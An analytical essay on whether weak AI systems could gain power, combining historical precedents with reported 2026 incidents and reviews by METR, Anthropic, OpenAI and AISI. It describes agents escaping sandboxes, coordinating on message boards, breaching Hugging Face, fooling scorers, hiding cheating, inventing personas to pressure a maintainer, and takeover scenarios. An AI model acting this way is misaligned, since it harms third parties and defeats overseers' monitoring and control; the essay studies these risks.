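The person who hands a job to AI is often not the person who loses power. When a company replaces its staff with AI, the staff lose influence and the shareholders may gain it. If the AI does what the shareholders want and stops when they tell it to, it has gained no power over them. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the existing debate is about power concentrating in a small group of people, and argue that much of that power could go to AI systems instead.

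One argument that people would keep their power is that the law would still protect their property. Few shareholders today understand what their companies do from day to day, yet they still collect the profits and can replace the managers. A company run by AI could work the same way, especially since an AI can't legally own anything. And if most voters were poor while machines produced enormous wealth, a politician could win an election by promising to share it.

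Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. The first point weakens the comparison with shareholders, who rely on human accountants, regulators and courts. If AI did all those jobs too, an owner's control would depend on all of those systems being honest. The defence is much stronger if developers learn to make AI reliably follow its owner's intentions, because an owner could then ask whether the company was drifting away from what they wanted and get an honest answer.

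The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, calls the paper one of the smarter arguments of its kind but is far from convinced. He doubts that humans were ever in control, and expects cheap AI to lead to a decentralised world with many human owners. He notes that a lone individual would have almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet society hardly ever unites to exploit such a person. Cowen sees no good reason to expect AI systems to collude against people, since Chinese and American systems would probably not cooperate much, and he thinks "checks and balances forever" is far more likely.

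Cowen's point about collusion is a good reply to Christiano's scenario, where many systems have to fail together, but it only partly answers Kulveit's, which doesn't require collusion. Employers can stop hiring people who cost more than a machine without conspiring. The comparison to a lone individual is also doubtful. Most people benefit from rules that protect individuals because they are individuals themselves, but AI systems might have no such stake in rules that protect humans.

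His point about ownership is harder to answer, and the example of rentier states supports it. Oil wealth can free a government from relying on its citizens, but the country is then ruled by a family or by generals, not by the oil. By the same mechanism, AI would by default give power to whoever owned it. That could be terrible for everyone else, but it wouldn't be a case of AI gaining power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, likewise predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI.

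AI itself would gain this power only if the owners also lost control, either because their systems were misaligned or because nobody could follow what the systems did. Concentrated ownership could make that easier. If a handful of people owned the systems that ran the economy and the army, a misaligned AI would only have to deceive or outlast those people, because everyone else would already have lost the means to correct it.

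## What human groups that rose from weakness show

Writers who think a weak AI could gain great power often point to people who rose from weakness. These people faced the main difficulty in the early-weakness argument, because stronger rivals could see their first steps and could have stopped them. But history books are mostly about people who succeeded, so these cases are easy to misuse.

### Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan

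In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI without robots could still gain power using only words, pictures and sounds. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained absolute control of large parts of the world by using words to get millions of people to fight for them. If humans could do this, Ord argues, we should assume that something far more intelligent could too.

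Ord doesn't go into how the three men rose, but the details matter here, because other people had chances to stop each of them.

*Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) points out that Hitler first gained power through democratic processes and then removed the checks on it bit by bit. The German authorities stopped his first attempt to take power, a coup in 1923, but he served only about nine months of a five-year sentence. His party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and was the largest in parliament by 1932. President Hindenburg then made him chancellor because conservative politicians wanted his supporters' backing and thought they could control him.

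Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, which let him fill other posts with people loyal to him. Lenin noticed within a year and urged the party to remove him from the post. Other leaders discussed the warning after Lenin's death and kept Stalin anyway, partly because they feared Trotsky more.

Genghis Khan spent decades uniting the Mongol tribes and took many of the people he defeated into his own army. The Jin dynasty, which ruled northern China, had long set the tribes against one another. It gave the young Genghis Khan a title for helping it fight the Tatars, and he later invaded its territory.

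Rivals noticed much of what these men were gaining but allowed it because the men were useful to them, often against someone they feared more. This counts against the premise that people who notice small gains will undo them.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looks at three small forces that quickly conquered much larger societies. He gives roughly these figures:

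| | Own force | Local allies | Opponents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | 500 men at first, 1,000 at the end | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the end | 80,000–300,000 warriors at the end | About two years |
| Pizarro in Peru | 168 men at first | Some of the Inca generals | An empire much bigger than the Aztec one | Decades, though he captured the emperor almost at once |
| Afonso in the Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 men | Local forces in many places | Richer states, some with more cannon | Seven years |

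Historians give similar numbers for the Spaniards. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a university textbook, puts Cortés's force at 600 men. *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992) confirms that 168 men helped capture the Inca emperor Atahualpa.

Historians disagree more with how people tell the story. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent histories and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and the two sides may have been about equal in size. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, sees the city's fall as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples, some of whom used the Spaniards for their own purposes.

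The puzzle is how the 1% ended up ruling their own allies. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. He thinks the Spaniards had somewhat better technology, and also better strategy and diplomacy because they had done this before. Kicza supports the point about experience, noting that from the conquest of the Canary Islands onwards, the Spaniards' standard method was to capture the local ruler and govern through him. Guns mattered less, because few of the men carried them and they had little effect on very large armies.

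Atahualpa could have stopped Pizarro easily. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, he had about 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear. Pizarro's obvious weakness seems to have helped him get close enough to ambush Atahualpa. Kokotajlo suggests that the emperor's soldiers then held back partly because they feared for his life.

Cortés also had to defeat a Spanish force twice as large as his own, which the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. He recruited the survivors. Defying a governor like this was normal, according to Kicza. When an expedition found a rich territory, its members usually disowned the governor who had authorised it, founded a town to make this look legal, and sent an agent to the king, who might not have heard of the expedition before. The king usually sided with the successful leader, since he could do little else, and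 the crown took a fifth of the gains. The first viceroy reached Mexico 14 years after the conquest. The crown eventually curtailed Cortés's power, as Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* notes, but kept the territory he had conquered.

This is probably the more useful comparison with AI, because a developer whose AI had broken the rules and made the company a fortune would also have a reason to forgive it.

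### How much disease mattered

After critics objected that he had underrated the role of disease, Kokotajlo added a caveat that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew the caveat after reading three history books.

The evidence is mixed. According to an extract from *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, smallpox reached Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520, months before the city fell, and killed the Aztec king. An epidemic had also killed the Inca ruler, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war. The book still raises problems with treating disease as the only cause. Cortés had taken an emperor hostage before the smallpox outbreak, but the Aztecs had also driven him out of the city by then.

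Kokotajlo's best reply to this caveat is that Afonso had no help from plague or civil war. The caveat still looks right, because Afonso was trying to take ports, while Cortés and Pizarro overthrew empires, and both did so during epidemics.

### Afonso in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque fought for the king of Portugal, who wanted to control the Indian Ocean's trade by seizing its most important ports. He took them one at a time, and after a failure he could sail away and try again. He captured Goa in February 1510, lost it in May and retook it in November with about 1,700 Portuguese. The next year, 1,500 Portuguese and 800 auxiliaries took Malacca from about 20,000 defenders.

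Afonso had not completed the plan by 1513, though Kokotajlo writes that he had. That year he attacked Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, with 2,500 men, but the scaling ladders broke and he withdrew by midday. Without Aden, the Portuguese couldn't stop merchants from shipping spices to Egypt. They also didn't secure Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

The great Asian empires could have resisted Europeans much more if Europeans had threatened what they cared about most. *Myths of military revolution* argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by winning local allies and especially by deferring to powerful non-Western states. According to the New York Journal of Books review of J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans were realistic about their poor chances against Asia's large armies. A weak AI could likewise pursue only gains that nobody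 powerful wanted to fight over, although this would limit how much power it could gain.

### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company was founded in 1600 and spent most of its first 150 years trading. It fought the Mughal Empire in the 1680s and lost. The emperor Aurangzeb fined the Company but let it resume trading, which brought silver into his empire. This was a successful correction, in Carlsmith's sense, but it left the Company in place. After Aurangzeb died in 1707, the empire began to break up, and nobody of comparable strength was left to correct the Company again.

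In 1757 the Company's commander, Robert Clive, made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, a general who wanted to replace Bengal's ruler. About 3,000 Company troops then defeated an army of roughly 50,000 at Plassey, because Mir Jafar kept much of it out of the fighting. The Company made about £2.5 million from the victory. It put Mir Jafar on the throne and removed him three years later. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and the revenue helped pay for a larger army.

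*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels for the dangers of superintelligence, describes the Company as drifting from trade into government as its leverage grew, and treats this as a template for AI systems that people introduce to manage trade or logistics. This is about half right, since the Company did grow rich and well connected through trade, which many people in Bengal profited from and had no wish to stop. But it then took power within about eight years, through a conspiracy and a war. This combination of lawful growth and sudden seizure resembles the Cold Takes scenario, in which AI systems are already numerous and useful before they turn on people.

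The British government took over the Company's territories in 1858. As in Mexico, the sponsor intervened late and took the gains for itself without returning them to the people who had lost them.

### The attempts that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. After noticing Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted a similar third case from the same period. He searched for about 20 minutes and found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. He also writes that the conquistadors didn't have many failures for each success.

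The successful prediction is decent evidence that Europeans had some real advantage and weren't just lucky. It is poor evidence about how often such attempts succeed, because a search for great conquerors tends to miss the expeditions that failed. A better test would have been to list every expedition of the period, then look up what happened to each.

When asked about failed conquistadors at his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved or otherwise died. He added that this very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. Kicza describes an expedition to the Río de la Plata in which most of the men, including their leader, Mendoza, died within a year from disease, hunger and attacks. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire, but he lost many people in the snow of the Andes and then found that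 another Spaniard had got there first. Dyck notes that most histories of the conquest of Peru mention this expedition only in passing.

The success rate depends almost entirely on which attempts we count. If we count Cortés, Pizarro and the six to twelve failures Kokotajlo counts, it is between 14% and 25%. If we count only Cortés, Pizarro and Alvarado, it is two out of three. If we count everyone who ever hoped to rule a country, as Ord's examples might lead us to, the rate must be tiny, but nobody knows the number.

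The cases also aren't independent. Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, and all three of Kokotajlo's conquerors came from the same corner of Europe within about 30 years. Longer lists don't solve the problem, because they too consist mostly of winners, as do the takeover examples in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which include the Normans, the Manchus and the Bolsheviks. Some, such as the British in Australia, were the stronger side from the start, so they show little about rising from weakness.

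### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The successful groups had several advantages that AI systems lack, including legal standing. Cortés could found a town and petition the king, the East India Company had a royal charter, and Hitler could hold office. The groups also had human bodies, which Pizarro needed to kidnap an emperor. Kokotajlo accepts that representing a large state may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get an audience with the emperors.

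Perhaps the most important difference between the conquistadors and a misaligned AI is that the AI would start out on computers that belong to its opponents. The Aztecs could kill the Spaniards in Mexico, but they couldn't reach Spain to stop more from coming. Hitler is a closer parallel in this respect, since the German state held him in prison in 1924 and released him.

These groups also all had human allies. The Tlaxcalans joined strangers to fight a shared enemy, so an AI might find human allies too. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two human groups in which the one with AI advisers wins and the advisers gradually become its real rulers.

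People may also protect an AI because they depend on it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed as chief executive in November 2023. The board had the authority to remove him, but more than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. However, Altman could plead his own case to people who knew him, and employees might not risk their jobs for a model they could replace with a rival's.

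AI systems may have advantages that the conquistadors lacked. Mendoza could not restore the men he lost, but Ord, in Nautilus, imagines an AI that hides thousands of backup copies around the world that could continue if the original were destroyed. A developer can also give a new skill to every copy of a model at once, whereas Pizarro had about a decade to learn from Cortés. The conquistadors won despite fighting one another, so AI systems might not need perfect unity either.

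The defenders may be better prepared too. Atahualpa had probably never heard what happened to the Aztec emperor, whereas anyone guarding a data centre can read about both conquests. Neither the defenders nor any AI has experience of an AI takeover.

Kicza's account of who joined these expeditions also bears on whether a weak AI would try to gain power. Many of the men were in debt, had missed out when earlier colonists divided up the land and labour, or had just arrived from Spain. Colonists who already had land, workers or a profession usually stayed at home. This fits Carlsmith's view that whether an AI seeks power depends partly on how good its alternative is.

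### What to take from such cases

A single success refutes the claim that a weak party can never overtake a much stronger one, but it is very weak evidence of how often weak parties succeed. Someone who already believed that one attempt in a thousand succeeds would expect three successes in 3,000 attempts, so three famous successes shouldn't change their mind if there could have been that many attempts.

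The cases can help identify which steps an AI would need to take and what would make each one possible. Pizarro could control much of the Inca Empire by holding its ruler, Atahualpa, because Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him while he was a prisoner. Kidnapping a US president wouldn't work as well, since the vice president could take over. But an AI that got control of the administrator accounts at a large cloud company might be able to control thousands of machines. The company can already check whether one stolen password would be enough to take over those accounts.

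## What AI systems have done so far from a weak position

What AI systems have done can now be compared with what the conquistadors did. In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of an AI system seeking power in a misaligned way. By December 2026, there were many cases of AI agents taking access that nobody had meant them to have. In the largest case, agents expanded their access step by step for two months, starting on their developer's computers. People stopped most of this once they understood it, but that sometimes took months.

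### Earning money and making copies

An AI that wanted to grow outside its developer's control would have to pay for computing power or steal it. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of self-copying agents. It calculated that if agents captured 5% of the market in business email fraud, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which they could spend on chips.

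In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a benchmark called RepliBench to test models on the separate steps of copying themselves onto new servers. The best models could often rent servers and copy a model out of a weakly protected system. They did worse at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would keep running.

In a 2026 incident, lack of money slowed an AI system down but did not stop it. During a hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to open an online account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, and all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that didn't require a phone number.

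The best-known attempts to have AI earn money honestly are small shops. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a version of Claude, called Claudius, in charge of vending machines in Anthropic's offices. Claudius finds suppliers, negotiates prices with employees and orders the goods, while humans review its purchases and stock the fridge. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, says in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that the shop lost quite a bit of money because employees kept scamming it. One employee got $200 out of Claudius by claiming it had promised a discount. Anthropic and Andon Labs then added a second AI, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to stop Claudius from ruining the business.

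In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models and better tools had mostly ended the losses. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over one simulated year in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' virtual version. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and it made the money partly by lying to suppliers and withholding refunds it had promised to customers.

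None of these systems kept any money for itself. The shops give some support to the early-weakness argument, since the profits belong to somebody else and a human can veto each purchase. But the first shop failed mainly because Claudius was gullible, and better models seem to be less so.

### What METR found inside four companies

An AI working inside the company that made it needs less money, because the company already has the computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether such an AI could start a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

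Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal model and read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR then asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity for wrongdoing.

It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more specific about robustness, stating that the agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

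On means, the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

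This is the most direct evidence so far for the early-weakness argument. The agents were weak in the way the argument requires, and people could have undone what they gained. But both of METR's limits apply only if the company is already looking. If it suspects nothing, it won't investigate, and a deployment that couldn't survive an investigation might last a good while.

The study also depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and each could redact its own private information. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions. It expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

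### The attack on Hugging Face

When METR published in May 2026, agents at OpenAI had already started doing something that no one in charge understood until July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents gained access in steps. The company was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and most weren't supposed to reach the internet or each other. The agents could use an internal server that supplied software packages, and on May 12 one left a note there asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the server became a message board. An agent used the server to reach the internet on May 26, and a month later agents had administrator access to the server.

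On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, closed one of the routes the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server. The rebuild wiped the agents' message board, though the team didn't know how important the board was. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had a new board.

The second board was much busier. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the week of July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reporting that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board to help one another cheat. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging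 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the board held over 70,000 messages and files after less than a week. She had expected to find a handful of agents that had broken out separately.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained passwords to other systems. Then they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster on July 19. A security alert that day led OpenAI to discover the rest of what the agents had done. Hugging Face had already announced a break-in on July 16, without knowing who was behind it.

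OpenAI responded by stopping the evaluations, quarantining the main model's weights and delaying its largest training runs. There is no sign that the agents kept any of their gains. They had held the second round for at most 11 days.

OpenAI had therefore corrected the same agents twice. On July 5 it removed what it had found, and the agents regained their access within days. From July 19 it treated the discovery as evidence about the model, and because it had the only copies, it could stop all of them. The first correction fits fairly well with the survival model in which detection removes only what people find, and the second with the one in which any detection ends the attempt. OpenAI could have stopped every copy in early July too, but it did not yet understand what it had found.

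An internal team at OpenAI noticed the early steps, the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access, in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't realise what they meant. A model in which people have a fixed chance of detecting each step omits this kind of failure, because in it whoever detects a step also recognises it and tells the people who can act.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, that monitoring covered most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of incident.

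OpenAI had started every one of the agents, and each stopped when its test run ended, so this was not quite a rogue deployment. But the message board outlasted them, which let new agents continue the work of earlier ones. Agents left their discoveries there for later agents, and one handed its work to another that had a larger budget for the same task.

### Smaller incidents and slow discoveries

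OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests, and it found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. The two organisations that Anthropic could contact hadn't noticed anything.

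Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the first review was incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much wider search that found a fourth case. In that case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026).

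AISI had its own incident in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs involved Mythos 5, about one in five of all the runs it took part in. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI shut everything down within about an hour of its first alert.

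Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had paused another unreleased model after it left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In September, outsiders found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on an obscure German wiki, which the agents had turned into a message board during a research task. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own.

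On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude submitted a form saying it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police first heard of it in October, when Anthropic told them.

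| Incident | What the AI gained | Time before anyone acted | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first message board | Internet access and control of an internal server | 54 days | The server crashed |
| OpenAI's second message board | Access to Hugging Face and an OpenAI cluster | Up to 11 days | Hugging Face noticed a break-in; OpenAI got a security alert |
| Three Anthropic tests | Passwords, some company data | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts |
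| A fourth Anthropic test | Access to one outside system | About seven months | Anthropic searched more transcripts |
| AISI's exercise | Fake accounts, but no approval for the malicious code | Three days | General security monitoring |
| False police tip | Nothing | Over eleven weeks until the police knew | Anthropic told them |

People found the loud cases fairly quickly and the quiet ones slowly. This is a problem for the early-weakness argument, which depends on people noticing small gains. Seven months is a long time for the reversal argument, because an AI whose capacity doubled every month would grow more than a hundredfold in that time. However, none of the AI systems in the quiet cases was growing. Each had stopped when its test ended and made no further use of what it had taken, which is partly why people were slow to notice.

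The incidents have also led to some of the wider corrections that Carlsmith hoped warning shots would bring. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had left their test environments.

### Finishing a task or seeking lasting power

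In almost every case, the agents were trying to finish the tasks people had given them. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In its three July cases, Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

The Hugging Face attack fits this too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So the trouble came overwhelmingly from agents that were stuck. They soon found a general way to get the answers by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got them. Greenblatt reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got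 their answers, so the many agents that had already had the correct answer for days gained nothing from the attack.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that such software can do terrible damage without it.

That is a fair description of the motive, but it is less reassuring than it might seem, because instrumental convergence does not depend on an AI wanting power for its own sake. Carlsmith's hypothetical grid controller hacks into extra computers only to supply town A better, and he counts that as seeking power. By that standard, the OpenAI agents also sought power, since they had a narrow goal, found that passwords and servers would help, and took them.

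These agents mostly lacked a goal that would outlast the task. An agent that wants access only until its test ends has no reason to keep that access afterwards, protect its weights, bring later models into a plan, or be patient. The early-weakness argument predicts that a careful AI would hold back for fear of correction. These agents didn't, apparently because they had no long-term prospects to protect. They are the reckless systems that the argument expects people to catch, so they provide very little evidence about whether a careful one exists.

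OpenAI describes some agents that went further. They stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the "swarm". A few deliberately ended their own test runs to gather information for the others. This behavior is the closest in the record to seeking power as a general resource, and it emerged within a week among agents that had started out trying to get a better test score. Agents also sometimes tried to hide their cheating, mostly from the automated scorer and with limited success.

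Other agents refused. Some read the message board, concluded that the activity was unethical and left. At least one tried to stop the others from moving private data.

The models in Anthropic's cases also behaved differently from one another. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated incidents. AISI's Mythos 5 results support this warning.

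Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of recklessness. Developers train models on large numbers of practice tasks, and some of these reward cheating by mistake. In April, Anthropic checked its own practice tasks and flagged over 10% for problems. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat at. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

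If that is right, developers can reduce the behaviour by fixing the tasks. Precautions at the time of use also seem to help. OpenAI found that its models became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the ExploitGym test when it added the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. Most of the incidents involved models running without such protections, so they probably overstate how badly ordinary customers' agents behave. The incidents may better reflect how models behave inside an AI company, where a rogue deployment would be most dangerous.

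In tests with invented scenarios, AI systems have shown motives that look more like their own. Anthropic describes agents that went against a user's instructions to protect another model or to steer a human colleague, and in its earlier experiments models blackmailed people. METR gives such demonstrations little weight in judging the motives of real agents. That seems reasonable for estimating how often this behavior occurs, since the experimenters went looking for it. But the scenarios do show that current models can act on such motives when the situation suggests them.

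### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent at OpenAI was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but decided to stop, reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission.

Reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the task's designer didn't intend, spread through the group within hours. Greenblatt reports that more than 50 agents posted on the second message board soon after its first message, and that they had their general-purpose cheat within four hours. Later, one agent found a way to get files out of Hugging Face, and hundreds of others were using it the same day. OpenAI found that the agents had begun to influence one another's reasoning through their messages and didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on.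 It's hard to tell how many would have cheated on their own, because complicated cheating had already become more common during the main model's training.

Karnofsky's case for the reversal argument depends on a large population of AI systems acting together against people, which critics such as Cowen doubt would happen. Hundreds of OpenAI agents did act together without anyone asking them to, though they also got in each other's way and ignored one another's requests to pause. Most were copies of one model, and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, so their behavior is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

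Agents' choices aren't independent, which is a problem for the early-weakness argument. Even if 95 agents in 100 have scruples, that might not matter much if the other five can persuade most of them to set those scruples aside. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for any others working on the same problem, and later agents found and used them without needing a plan agreed in advance.

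However, a large group of agents is easier to notice than one. The volume of the OpenAI agents' traffic first exposed them, and a single careful agent wouldn't have produced that much.

### Reviews since the summer

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its first supporting claim is that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, and it lists among its limitations that this claim might be wrong.

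In October, METR staff reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

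A second review, with much more access, followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It adds that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold meant as an early warning that AI was speeding up AI research.

So the best-informed outside judgement available supports the early-weakness argument for the systems of mid-2026, and for the same reason, that they were not capable enough. That reason is also the one most likely to stop being true, because a more capable model could make it false even if every safeguard worked. Fable 5.2 came out in November, four months after the date both reviews cover.

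Cotra thinks AI systems' weak position could end soon. She writes that the Hugging Face incident feels more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the scenario she fears, agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and weaken the systems that might detect it. People keep supplying computing power and building better models, and the agents recruit each new model. As the company hands over more of its work, the agents come to control the company while governments and armies depend on its systems.

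The early-weakness argument implies that incremental power gains of exactly this kind are unlikely. "More than half" is an impression that can't really be measured, and the later steps are much harder than anything the agents did in July. A deployment that lasted through several generations of models would need stealth and strategic judgement, where METR found agents weakest, and the July agents hardly tried to hide from people. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. There is some support for this, since OpenAI wiped the agents' message board on July 5 without understanding what it was.

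The first step of Cotra's scenario, setting up a hidden, persistent deployment, will soon be testable. At the end of August 2026, she estimated that leading agents would probably be capable of it by the end of February 2027.
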